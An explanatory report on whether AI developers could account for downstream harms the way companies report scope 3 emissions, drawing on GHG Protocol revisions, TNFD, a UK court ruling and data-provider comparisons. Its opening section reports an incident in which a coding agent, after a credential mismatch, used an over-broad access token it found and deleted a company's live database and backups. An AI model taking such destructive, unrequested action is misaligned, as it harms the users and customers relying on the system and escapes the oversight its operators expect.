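# Accounting for the downstream harms of AI models: lessons from scope 3 emissions and nature-related reporting

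## Scope 3 emissions, nature-related reporting and the AI supply chain

Downstream harms of an AI model are harms to people, organisations, society or nature that arise when someone other than the model's developer deploys or uses it. The developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. Developers publish a good deal about how their models perform in tests, but they have no standard way to report what happens after other firms build products on them. Companies have faced a similar problem in climate reporting since the early 2000s. They estimate the greenhouse gases that their suppliers and customers release, and report these as scope 3 emissions. A newer framework takes a similar approach to damage to nature. Whether AI developers could account for harms in this way is an open question.

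An incident from April 2026 shows what one entry might involve. PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding tool whose AI agent carries out programming tasks with little supervision. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

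In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, the firm that hosted the database, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The backups also disappeared from view. According to Crane's account in TechRound, rental staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive reaching Crane, and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

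Anthropic could truthfully name the model and say that PocketOS reached it through Cursor. If it had kept the requests and could find them, it could perhaps also describe what the model wrote before the deletion. Its own records would not show how many people were left at a counter without a car. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway held the facts about the token's reach, the missing confirmation step and the state of the backups. The reported size of the loss also depends on the source and the date. In the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident with economic and reputational harm. Its AI-generated summary lists lost reservations and customer records but leaves out the recovery. A careful entry would probably record one outage of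 about 30 hours that affected one business and an unknown number of its customers' customers, with the data recovered and the model's share of the cause undetermined.

### The three scopes

Climate accounting has rules for recording events on other companies' premises. They come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership between the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of large companies. The two agreed in late 1997 to work on a common method, according to GHG Protocol's *About Us*. In 1998, which GHG Protocol gives as its launch year, the institute and partners including BP and General Motors published a report calling for standardised measurement. The first Corporate Standard followed in 2001, and *What's Scope 3 Good For?* (Condon, 2023) traces the term "scope 3" to that year.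 In 2023, 97% of the S&P 500 companies that reported to CDP, a global disclosure programme, used the protocol.

Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, from sources it owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain. For a washing-machine maker, the gas burned in its factory boilers falls under scope 1, the electricity for its assembly line under scope 2, and the electricity households use to run the machines under scope 3. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company has control over its direct emissions and influence over its indirect ones. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had influence rather than control.

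For the first decade of scope 3, the Corporate Standard let companies choose which scope 3 emissions to report, if any. GHG Protocol began work on a stricter supplement in 2008, tested a draft with 34 companies, and published it in 2011 as the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*. A company that claims to follow this standard has to report scope 3 emissions under its rules. The standard sorts these emissions into 15 categories. Those tied to what a company buys are upstream, and those tied to what it sells or to its investments are downstream.

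| Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|
| Purchased goods and services | Transportation and distribution of sold products |
| Capital goods | Processing of sold products |
| Fuel- and energy-related activities outside scopes 1 and 2 | Use of sold products |
| Transportation and distribution of purchases | End-of-life treatment of sold products |
| Waste from operations | Assets leased to others |
| Business travel | Franchises |
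| Employee commuting | Investments |
| Assets leased from others | |

A company's downstream emissions include those from products it gives away, so making a product free does not remove its emissions from the company's total. This is directly relevant to AI because several developers give models away.

The standard's primary goal is to help companies see where in the value chain their emissions arise, especially the largest sources, or "hot spots", so that they can work on the largest opportunities for reduction. National Grid, an electricity and gas company, drew up a full inventory and found that the use of the products it sold was by far its biggest scope 3 source. It then used this result in setting targets. The standard's figures are explicitly meant for comparing a company with itself over time. They do not support comparisons between companies, because differences may come from the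 method or from a company's size and structure. An AI inventory built the same way would have the same limit. It could show a developer that most of its known harm came from, say, coding agents with access to live systems. It would not show which developer's models were safest, though readers would surely be tempted to use it for that comparison.

The 2011 environmental rules are due to be replaced, which matters to anyone copying them today. GHG Protocol is merging its standards for the three scopes with ISO 14064-1, the rival carbon accounting standard of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans to hold a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the merged standard in the last quarter of 2028.

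A scope 3 inventory also counts the greenhouse gases released but not the damage they cause, such as floods and failed harvests. Companies can leave the damage out because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is released, and because they can convert methane and the other main gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. AI harms have no comparable common unit, so an account of them would have to describe the damage itself, in whatever form it took.

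Nature-related reporting has the same difficulty, so it is a useful second model. The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD), a group drawn from companies and financial institutions, started work in 2021 and published its recommendations in 2023. It asks companies to report how they depend on nature and how they affect it. A mine that clears forest and draws water from a dry river basin has two impacts that nobody can sensibly add together, so its report lists them separately, each with its own measure and location. Likewise, AI harms such as a day without bookings at a rental desk and a biased hiring decision have no common unit.

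### Who stands between the model and the person harmed

The AI supply chain starts with the developer. A cloud host supplies the computers on which the model runs, unless the developer owns them. An application builder turns the model into a product, and a deployer puts it to use. The user types the request or sets the task, and the person affected by the result may never have touched the product. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from BSA, a trade association of software companies, gives an example in which one company develops a model, a second integrates it into an application, and a third uses the application to summarise documents about its financial transactions. Both the second and third companies are deployers in the broad sense of the term, which covers any organisation that uses a model in a product, service or decision.

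Real cases match the chain only roughly. In the April incident, Anthropic was the developer and Cursor the application builder. PocketOS was deployer, user and victim, and the people affected included rental firms and their customers, who had no dealings with Anthropic or Cursor. Railway, which hosted the database and not the model, is outside the chain, but its interface executed the deletion. A list of the developer's customers and their customers would not have included Railway.

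Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, sets out seven basic supply chain configurations identified by researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies. They range from a single company that builds a system for itself to chains in which one firm combines components from several others. The configurations differ in who has the skill, access and power to find and fix a fault. For the purposes of a developer's report, most of that variation depends on how the developer makes the model available to others.

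Some developers run their own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so the developer is also the deployer and only the users are outside the company. Brown writes that a company has the most control, and a clear responsibility to assess the risks, when it builds and operates a system in-house. A consumer chatbot comes close to this, except that millions of users decide what to ask it.

Cursor paid for access to a model through an interface. In this arrangement, the customer's software sends queries to a model on servers the developer runs or rents, and receives answers. Brown says this gives the developer a high level of control, since it can restrict prohibited uses by technical means as well as by contract. The customer may understand the system only in outline and lack the expertise to correct errors in the underlying model. Only the developer can change the model, but it sees little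 of the setting in which the model is used, which the customer knows.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and train further on their own machines. Meta distributed its Llama models this way. Brown observes that a developer knows less about a model and has less control over it once another company has direct access to it and retrains it on its own data. Developers may also find it hard to track users who download a model without notifying anyone. Requests to these copies don't pass through the developer, so it has no logs of them. If Cursor's agent had run on an open-weight model, the model's developer might have learned of the deletion only from the news.

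Distance along the chain also affects how responsible people feel. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged harms but saw dealing with them as someone else's job. Manufacturers could once say much the same about emissions from the fuel their products burned. Scope 3 reporting put a figure for those emissions in the manufacturers' own accounts, though it did not make them liable.

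### Earlier uses of the scopes for AI

Researchers have already applied the three scopes to AI, mostly to count carbon. In a typical example, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) puts leaked coolant from data centres in scope 1, the electricity for training models and answering queries in scope 2, and the manufacture of hardware and data centres in scope 3. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that scope 1 is usually minimal and that published assessments rarely quantify scope 3, which makes it a major source of underreporting. Because this accounting covers only emissions, two queries that draw the same electricity get the same entry, even if one produces a recipe and the other a phishing email. It would also leave out the harms at issue in the PocketOS case.

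*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) considered the effects of using AI as well as its emissions. In a sample of 100 papers from a leading 2021 conference on natural language processing, none reported energy use or emissions, and only 3% gave the location of the computing. The main remedy proposed was a short standard form to accompany each model. For effects that arise later, when other people reuse the research, the paper proposed borrowing the three scopes from emissions accounting. Scope 1 covers emissions from a paper's own experiments. Scope 2 covers the paper's effect on other researchers and practitioners who use the technology to reduce emissions, and scope 3 covers the use of the technology to reduce emissions or for other positive impact.

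The paper follows the GHG Protocol less closely than it appears to. By its own account, its three scopes correspond to the Protocol's scopes 2, 3 and 3. Its two downstream scopes cover benefits, whereas the corporate standard counts customers' emissions and leaves avoided emissions to a separate set of rules. Hershcovich and colleagues also expected statements about indirect impact to be more abstract and harder to assess, since authors can only estimate it. They still saw a reason to try, writing that companies increasingly have to answer for their commitments, while researchers can pass responsibility on to the practitioners who use their work.

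As of December 2026, no published standard appears to apply scope 3 accounting to AI harms in general, though some proposals call for parts of one without using the name. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that providers disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outside researchers to study how development decisions affect fairness downstream, because little is currently known about that link. A developer's customer list would be roughly equivalent to a car maker's sales records. A car maker can use those records to estimate emissions because burning a litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, but nobody has yet worked out a corresponding figure for the fairness of a model used by others.

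## Deciding which downstream harms belong in a developer's report

Every inventory needs a boundary, and the boundary is hardest to draw for products a company has already sold. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 TWG Group B Meeting Minutes* (2025), one member of the working group revising the scope 3 standard asked whether a manufacturer should count its customers' trips to the shop, or the construction of the roads they drive on. An AI developer would face similar questions about harms. The carbon rules answer some of these questions, and a developer's report would share most of their weaknesses.

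### Processing, use and lifetime

Two of the 15 scope 3 categories matter most here. Category 10 covers the processing of intermediate products by the companies that buy them, and category 11 covers the end use of goods and services. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026), a set of slides for a February discussion, gives an example in which one company makes ethylene, another turns it into resin, and others mix in additives, extrude a pipe and install it. Processing could end at any of these steps, because the standard doesn't define "use". The same problem arises when one firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data), another builds it into recruitment software and a third uses that software to fill vacancies. Where processing ends probably matters less for harm than for carbon, though some harms do belong to the processing stage, such as a leak of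 patients' records from the fine-tuning data.

Within category 11, companies must report direct use-phase emissions and can choose whether to report indirect ones. Direct emissions come from products that burn fuel or use electricity, from fuels that the company sells, and from products that release greenhouse gases during use. Indirect emissions come from products that use energy only indirectly, such as clothes that need washing. A company that sells a motor to a car maker counts the emissions from running the motor, not those from the whole car.

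A split along these lines would give odd results for AI. In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted the database with no person in between, so the harm was direct. In biased hiring, a recruiter often makes the final choice. A report limited to direct harms would include the deletion but miss much of the biased hiring, even when recruiters followed the model's ranking closely.

Members of the working group have also criticized these terms, and one said the definition of "direct" is circular. An option in the February slides would require companies to report significant emissions wherever their product materially influences the energy another product or system needs. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would report a hiring harm if its model materially influenced the recruiter's choice. That seems the better test, although GHG Protocol's staff note that companies would struggle to apply "influence"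 consistently.

Category 11 also requires a company to report a product's expected lifetime emissions in the year it sells the product. If a firm sells 1,000 gas boilers in 2026, and each will emit two tonnes a year for 15 years, its 2026 inventory shows 30,000 tonnes, most of which the boilers have not yet emitted. If the firm makes the boilers last 20 years, the figure rises to 40,000, so a more durable product looks worse. GHG Protocol recommends publishing product lifetimes alongside the total, and warns readers not to mistake the total for emissions that have already occurred.

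The working group is considering an alternative in which a company counts the year's emissions from all its products still in circulation, using usage data if possible. Some respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation thought usage data would suit software better. A developer that sells access by the request already has such data, and nothing it sells remains in use after the request. An open-weight release stays in use, like the boiler, but nobody knows for how long. For programs on customers' own servers, the software company SAP treats the announced end of maintenance as the end of the product's life, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026), the slides for an April session. But people can keep running an open-weight model after its developer stops supporting it. A forecast of every harm such a model will cause would be close to guesswork, and readers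 might well mistake it for a record of actual harms. Developers would do better to report harms in the year they occur and keep any forecast separate.

### The exemption for intermediate products

An ethylene maker may not know whether its product ends up in a water pipe, a toy or a fuel tank. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from March, reproduces the current text of section 6.4 of the Scope 3 Standard, which covers this situation. If a company's intermediate product has many potential uses, each with a different emissions profile, and the company cannot reasonably estimate the emissions that follow, it may leave out categories 9 to 12, which cover distribution, processing, use and end-of-life treatment. It has to disclose and justify the exclusion, and it should not exclude only some of the four categories.

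A general-purpose model seems to be a clear case for leaving downstream harms out of the report. The same model can suggest a recipe, rank job applicants and write a phishing email, and the developer often learns little about how a customer intends to use it. A developer could justify the exclusion in two sentences.

The exemption fits AI developers less well than it first seems, because a company whose product has many uses must also be unable to make a reasonable estimate. GHG Protocol's proposed new wording lists ways to make one, including market research, regional statistics and default scenarios. A polyester maker that cannot trace a given tonne can still find out roughly how much polyester goes into clothing. Likewise, a developer with millions of customers cannot say which of them will commit fraud next month, but it can be nearly certain that some will.

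It is also unclear whether a model is an intermediate product. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 TWG Phase 2 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a member's view that this depends on what customers do with a product rather than on the product itself. A screw can be a final product when used in an artwork and an intermediate one when a factory assembles it into something else. Similarly, a model is a final product for someone who chats with it on the developer's own site, but an intermediate product for Cursor. Large manufacturers with this problem have started to report two figures, one treating the product as final and the other treating it as intermediate, and a developer could do the same.

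The biggest difference between a model and a motor is how much control the maker keeps after the sale. A motor maker has no part in running a motor it sold three years ago. But a developer still controls every request to a hosted model, such as the one Cursor reached through an interface. The developer can refuse a request, limit a customer, change the model for everyone overnight or close an account.

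SAP's carbon accounts reflect this difference. SAP counts emissions from its cloud software in scopes 1 and 2 when it operates the infrastructure itself, and as a purchased service when another firm does. It puts only emissions from software on customers' servers in category 11, the use of sold products. By the same logic, the electricity used to generate a hosted model's answers belongs under the developer's own operations or purchases, while the electricity used to generate an open-weight model's answers belongs in category 11.

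Harms from a hosted model should not be counted under the developer's scope 1, because they occur away from the data centre where the electricity is used, as when a person loses money to a fraud. But hosting does weaken the argument for exempting the developer from reporting them. GHG Protocol's staff told the working group that the main argument for the exemption had been a lack of data on downstream use. A company that processes every request has a good deal of data, even if it lacks the context, as Anthropic did in the PocketOS case.

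### Loophole or honest gap

The exemption has critics inside the body that wrote it. On 16 January 2025, the subgroup responsible for boundaries debated whether to keep it. One member said that companies in oil and gas, chemicals and similar sectors use it as a loophole to avoid fully accounting for their fuels and chemicals. Another objected that the word "reasonably" might excuse a company that simply says it doesn't know. This member argued that carbon accounting had improved a lot in ten years and that ignorance might no longer be a good reason. Others wanted companies to start with rough estimates and improve them.

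The main defence came from a member with experience of a very large range of intermediate products. This member said that, even with the best intentions, some figures are not worth the cost of producing because they are highly uncertain and the company has almost no influence over the emissions. Another member said that mining companies can often calculate the emissions from processing their ore but know too little about where it ends up to produce reliable data. The Secretariat, GHG Protocol's permanent staff, asked whether full reporting would be reasonable for small and medium-sized firms, but nobody answered.

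In the indicative poll that followed, 14 of 21 members wanted to clarify the exemption and drop the rule that a company should exclude either every downstream category or none. Five wanted to stop treating intermediate products as a special case, and two abstained. Nobody voted to keep the text as it was or to make only editorial changes.

The majority's position, which drops the all-or-nothing rule, is the most useful one for AI. Under that rule, a developer that knew a fair amount about hiring tools but nothing about private fine-tuning could use its ignorance of fine-tuning to avoid reporting on hiring tools. Without the rule, it would report what it can estimate and exclude the rest. An AI version would have to go further and allow exclusions use by use, because a developer sells a handful of models, while a chemical company sells hundreds of products. But one member worried that companies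 would leave out parts of a category when they shouldn't, and a developer could likewise claim that it was unable to estimate the harms from its most embarrassing uses.

The argument that companies have little leverage over downstream harms applies only partly to AI developers. It is weak for a hosted model, since a developer that learns of a harmful pattern can change the model or its terms within days. It is much stronger for an open-weight model that thousands of users have already downloaded, though an estimate of its harms could still inform the developer's next release.

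### The 2026 proposals

In line with the poll, GHG Protocol's March 2026 report keeps the exemption, drops the warning against picking among categories, and limits exclusions to specific products whose emissions a company cannot reasonably estimate. Under the current standard, companies must account for all scope 3 emissions and disclose and justify any exclusions. The new text would require them to report at least 95% of their required emissions, a change that 87% of the working group supported. To show that the missing part is under 5%, a company would have to quantify the whole, though a rough estimate would be enough. Companies could leave trivial items such as paper clips uncounted within the 5%.

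Emissions excluded under the exemption don't count toward that limit, so a company can report "95%" while leaving out most of its emissions. For example, a company might have 100 units of required emissions, 60 of which come from intermediate products with unknown uses. It could exclude those 60, report 95% of the remaining 40, and meet the standard with only 38 units reported. A developer that treated most of its business as intermediate products could likewise publish an account that looks complete but covers only a small part of its harms.

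A percentage cannot work where the harms have no common unit. A more modest proposal in the same report would transfer well. Companies would mark a category "NA" if they expect no emissions in it, and "X" if they have left it out. A developer could use the same marks to distinguish harms it doesn't believe its model causes from harms it has not counted.

GHG Protocol also proposes a new category 16 for activities that a company enables, initiates or influences through its services, products or infrastructure but never owns or directly operates. The company must also earn money from the activity through recorded transactions. A broker who arranges the sale of a coal shipment is a typical case. A subcategory for licensing would let licensors report the emissions from activities their licences make possible.

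This describes a developer's position better than the motor example does. A developer whose model runs inside recruitment software enables an activity it doesn't own, and it earns a fee for each request. But an AI rule would need to drop the condition about money. A developer that publishes a model for free earns nothing from its users, so their activities would fall outside category 16, even though a company's downstream total normally includes free products.

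Category 16 would also be optional, except for the distribution of fuel and energy. This exception divided the working group in February 2026. Several members thought it inconsistent to single out one sector, and one asked whether a carrier of charcoal would have to report when a carrier of aluminium foil would not. Another member replied that oil and gas transport companies typically know what they are carrying and that the emissions are significant. Those two conditions could also be a sensible basis for compulsory reporting in AI. A developer that knows what a customer's product is for, and that it can do serious harm, has little reason to treat the entry as optional.

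The standard applies a looser test of relevance to optional emissions. One criterion is influence, meaning that the company could bring about or encourage a reduction. In the January 2025 meeting, 15 of 22 members preferred to keep the wording and add a list of examples as guidance, and only one wanted to define levels of influence. The list published in March 2026 includes product design, changes of business model and policies for choosing clients. For AI developers, the close equivalents are how they train a model, whether they release its weights and which customers they accept. But the influence criterion supports only a recommendation, so a company could ignore it and still meet the standard.

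### Software and products with many uses

The revision has also had to address software, which fits category 11 less well than physical goods do. The standard lists web-based software as a product with direct use-phase emissions but gives no clear method for calculating them. In March 2026, a working-group member argued that reporting digital use-phase emissions should be mandatory in category 11, according to minutes from GHG Protocol (2026).

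The closest parallel to an AI model inside another company's product is an example in the April slides, in which a firm supplies the software that switches a hybrid car between fuel modes. The slides list six sources of emissions that the software firm might count, including cloud storage for the car's data, the fuel in the engine and the refrigerant that leaks from the air conditioning. The software affects the fuel emissions indirectly, by changing how much the engine burns, much as a model that ranks job applicants affects whom the employer rejects. GHG Protocol's staff wrote that there is currently no way to allocate such indirect emissions to software suppliers. The summary of the April meeting from GHG Protocol (2026) lists no outcome on either components or digital products.

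Another item on the February agenda was products with multiple uses or diverse customer bases, a description that fits a general-purpose model almost exactly. The slides named the item without developing any options for it, but a member at the same meeting suggested that makers of intermediate goods should identify and disclose all reasonably expected final products, along with their main assumptions. A developer could adopt this suggestion immediately, because listing reasonably expected uses requires no harm estimates. The list would also make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance later.

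None of these rules is final. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) places the boundaries of categories 10 and 11 in the second phase of the work. GHG Protocol appears not to have released a consultation draft by early December 2026, which is in line with its timetable.

### Burning oil and making steel

In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered how certain an end use must be before someone has to count it. The court was ruling on a permit for oil wells at Horse Hill in southern England. The developer's environmental statement covered emissions at the site, roughly 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project, but left out the more than 10 million tonnes from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, argued that the council should have had both figures before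 it decided.

The court agreed with her by three votes to two. Both sides accepted that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned. The majority held that refining by another company did not break the link, and that the quantity was easy to estimate. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, contrasted oil with steel, which goes into so many products with different purposes that nobody could identify their likely effects or assess them meaningfully at the time of the decision. He also rejected the idea that the combustion was beyond the operator's control, because it could not happen without extraction. The dissenting judges thought emissions of this kind were a matter for national policy rather than for a local planning authority.

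The case concerned planning law, not company reports, and it left the council free to approve the wells after a proper assessment. Its distinction between oil and steel is still useful. A general-purpose model as a whole resembles steel, but one sold to a company whose only product is an AI girlfriend is much closer to oil, because the developer can name the use in advance. Scale can also make a use foreseeable. No one can say what a particular request will lead to, but across billions of requests some kinds of misuse are practically certain. The court had both certainty and a good estimate of the amount. Developers will often know that a harm will occur without being able to estimate its amount, which is enough to list the harm but not to quantify it.

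### Five cases

The rules and the judgment leave three possible tests for including an AI harm in the report: whether the developer could reasonably have expected it (foreseeability), whether the developer could have stopped it at the time (control), and whether the developer could make it less likely by other means (influence).

Control is a poor test for deciding which harms belong in a developer's report. Scope 3 exists for emissions that the reporting company does not control, so the test would exclude all of them. Minutes from GHG Protocol (2026) record that in February 2026 a working-group member who favoured some use of control mentioned a company that had removed the use phase from its carbon footprint because it had no say over how people use shampoo in the shower. The incentive would be worse for AI, because a developer could shorten its report by publishing a model's weights, since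 it would then control nothing that followed. It seems better to use foreseeability to decide whether a harm belongs in the report, and control and influence to decide what the developer should say it did about the harm.

The table applies this to five invented cases.

| Case | Foreseeability | Control at the time of use | Influence | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool built on a hosted model ranks older applicants lower | High, if the customer has declared the use | Partial: the developer runs the model, the employer sets the cut-off | Strong | Required |
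| A companion app on a hosted model deepens a lonely user's dependence | High | Partial: the developer runs the model, the app maker designs the character | Strong | Required |
| A fraudster uses the interface to write messages to pensioners | High in total, low for any one account | Strong until the text leaves the system | Strong | Required, as a total |
| Someone fine-tunes an open-weight image model to make sexual images of a classmate | High, given earlier cases | None | Mostly before release | Required, amount possibly unknown |
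| AI-written text gradually makes public information less reliable | General direction only | None over the whole | Weak for any one developer | Optional and separate |

The hiring tool is the easiest case to classify, but its harm is still hard to account for. The rule about motors suggests that the developer should report the effect of the ranking, not every injustice in the employer's recruitment. If the job advertisement had already put off older applicants, the model did not cause that part of the harm. Separating the model's effect from the rest would require data on who applied, how the model ranked them and whom the employer chose, most of which the employer holds. The developer can list the remaining harm before anyone decides what share of it to attribute to the developer.

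The developer knows the companion app's purpose from the product description. It may not know a user's age or state of mind, but it can expect an app with a million users to have some vulnerable ones, and it can require age checks or refuse to serve the customer. Dependence may build up over several months and span two reporting years, so counting harms in the year they occur would be less straightforward here than it was for the database deletion.

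Fraud differs because it breaks the developer's terms of use. It is still expected despite the ban, which is why the developer has a team to detect it, though the developer might argue that a forbidden use is not a use of its product. The report would have to give a total, perhaps the number of accounts closed for fraud, and mark the victims' losses as unknown unless banks or the police supplied the figures.

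The image model fine-tuned on a classmate's face is the most debatable of the required cases. It belongs in the report because people have put earlier open-weight image models to this use often enough for any developer releasing a new one to expect it, and because the developer could have filtered the training data or kept the weights private. A defender of the developer could object that fine-tuning, unlike refining oil, adds something the original lacked, in this case the classmate's face. On this view the model is closer to steel, and the person who shaped it into a weapon is to blame. This is a good argument about blame, but it is weaker as an argument against reporting a harm the developer could expect. A fair entry would describe the harm, list what the developer did before release and say if nobody knows how many people it has affected.

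Of the five harms, the effect on public information is the most like steel in Lord Leggatt's example. It has no identifiable event or victim, and the text comes from people as well as many developers' models. If developers had to report a figure, they would produce the kind of estimate that the exemption's defenders said was not worth its cost. A developer could instead describe the effect in a separate, optional part of the report, or mark it "X" and give the reason.

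## Estimating harm from usage figures and incident rates

A developer that decides to include fraud in its report must then estimate how much fraud there was. Companies face the same task with scope 3 emissions, which they almost always calculate rather than measure. Their method is simple enough for AI developers to copy, but the quality of the result depends on the inputs, and one of them is much harder to obtain for AI than for carbon.

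### Activity data and emission factors

The basic estimate multiplies the amount of each activity by the emissions assumed per unit of it, and adds up the results:

emissions = sum over all activities of (activity data × emission factor)

Suppose a washing-machine maker buys 6,000 tonnes of steel and sells 100,000 machines in a year. If making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the steel accounts for 12,000 tonnes of emissions. If each machine runs 200 times a year for ten years and uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours per wash, the machines will use 160 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, that adds 48,000 tonnes, for a total of 60,000. The maker knows how many machines it sold, but it has to guess how often people will use them. If it assumes 150 washes a year instead of 200, its estimate of emissions from using the same machines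 falls from 48,000 tonnes to 36,000.

*Scope for Divergence* (Ducoulombier, 2024) points out that companies mostly estimate their direct emissions in the same way. The inputs differ in how specific they are. Primary data come from activities in a company's own value chain, as when an employer asks its staff how far they commute and how. Secondary data are averages or stand-ins, such as government statistics on commuting.

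A company that lacks physical data can estimate its suppliers' emissions from its spending. It multiplies what it paid a supplier by the average emissions per dollar in that supplier's industry. These averages come from models that divide a country's emissions among its industries based on the money that flows between them. The method is cheap and covers the whole economy, but it barely reflects what any particular supplier does. If a supplier halves its emissions, the buyer's figure stays the same, as INFORMS's *ESG Analytics Has a Translation Problem* (2026) observes. By the same arithmetic, a buyer that negotiates a 10% discount appears to cut the emissions from that purchase by 10%.

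Under the current standard, companies describe their data and give the percentage of emissions they calculated with data from suppliers and other partners. In its March 2026 draft, GHG Protocol proposes that companies also split the tonnes in each category by type of data. The split had 80% support in the working group, but two versions of the data tiers are still under consideration.

| First option | Second option |
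|---|---|
| Measured or specific: physical measurement, or activity data and emission factors that are both specific | Primary: primary activity data with a representative emission factor |
| Other: physical data that are not specific enough for the top tier | Secondary: secondary activity data, or an unrepresentative emission factor |
| Spend-based: emissions per unit of money | Spend-based: emissions per unit of money |
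| Unclassified | Unclassified (may be dropped) |

The tiers describe where a number came from, and GHG Protocol cautions that this alone does not indicate its accuracy. For example, a careless survey of employees still counts as primary data. The last tier is open even to companies that are "unable or unwilling" to sort their emissions, so a company could presumably put its entire inventory there.

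### How far the estimates disagree

Investors often get scope 3 figures from data providers, which collect what companies report and estimate much of the rest. Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues (2022), in *Scope 3 Emissions*, compared three of the largest, Bloomberg, Refinitiv Eikon and ISS, on 6,725 matched annual totals from 2013 to 2019. Bloomberg and Refinitiv both passed on companies' own figures, yet their totals agreed to within 1% in only 68% of cases. ISS replaced the reported figures with modelled ones, and only about 5% of its totals came within 20% of the other providers'. When the researchers sorted each provider's totals into ten equal groups by size, 22% fell in the same group for ISS and Bloomberg, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

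A later survey, *GHG Consistency Among Data Providers* (Bernstein, Panthi and colleagues, 2024), compared seven providers' figures for 2021 emissions. Correlations between providers' scope 3 figures ranged from 73% to 99% for the S&P 500, and from 42% to 89% for a global index of nearly 3,000 securities, where fewer companies report. The seven lists of the global index's 15 largest scope 3 emitters had only three companies in common. A single extreme value can sharply lower a correlation, so these percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement about a typical company. The providers' overall totals were roughly similar, which suggests that the method can be tolerable for a whole market but poor for a single company.

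Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. Ducoulombier describes CDP's comparison of Johnson Controls and United Technologies, two manufacturers of electrical equipment and engines. Johnson Controls collected data from its direct suppliers, while United Technologies modelled the whole supply chain behind its purchases. United Technologies' emissions figure for purchased goods and services was 11 times as high, or seven times after adjusting for revenue. Part of that gap is a difference in coverage, but a reader could not tell how much from the totals alone.

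Data providers also choose when to replace reported figures with estimates. LSEG's *Greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions estimation model* (2025) explains that the firm prefers reported data unless they fail its quality requirements or are materially lower than its specialised model's estimate. This catches companies that leave out some of their emissions. But if the provider corrects low figures but not high ones, this will tend to push its totals up.

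Companies often omit scope 3 categories. In the Bloomberg data for 2010 to 2019, they reported on average fewer than four of the 15. Business travel appeared in 84% of the annual breakdowns but made up less than 1% of the emissions, while the use of sold products appeared in 18% and made up about two-thirds. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that filling the gaps with industry medians would raise the totals by 60%. MSCI's *Material, But Missing* found a similar pattern in data from May 2025, with only 13% of companies in a broad global index reporting on their most material categories. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to count whatever its filters already catch.

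Nguyen and colleagues also tried to predict the emissions of companies that report nothing, using revenue, staff numbers and other financial data. Their best model for the overall total was typically off by a factor of about six. Predicting each category separately and adding up the results reduced this to just under four. Business travel was the easiest category to predict, with errors of a factor of about two and a half. For the processing of sold products, simple models were off by a factor of more than ten. Downstream emissions were generally harder to predict than upstream ones, which is discouraging for an inventory of AI harms, since all of those harms would be downstream.

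Carbon figures for AI companies themselves are no more reliable. *Scope 1, 2, and 3 Carbon Measurements Show Big Variations* (Gidwani, 2026) compared three sources' estimates for more than 60 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard deviation of the differences was 42% for scope 1, 71% for scope 2 and 94% for scope 3. Gidwani's firm sells ratings that combine many sources, so it has an interest in showing that single sources are unreliable, but the academic comparison supports the same conclusion.

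### Two totals for the same electricity

A company that measures its electricity use accurately can still report very different emissions totals for that electricity, depending on the accounting method. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for, and lets it count certificates from renewable power plants.

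Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) reports location-based scope 2 emissions of 12.03 million tonnes for the 2025 fiscal year, up 21% from 9.96 million a year earlier. Market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million to 2.71 million tonnes. S&P Global (2026) links this increase to Microsoft's decision to pause its purchases of certificates from existing renewable plants. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) attributes the 25% rise in the company's total emissions partly to growth in infrastructure and partly to changes in how it buys electricity.

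The choice also affects totals across all three scopes. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* recalculated the 2024 figures with location-based electricity. Microsoft's total rose from 15.5 million to 25.2 million tonnes and Google's from 15.2 million to 23.4 million, though neither company had broken any rules.

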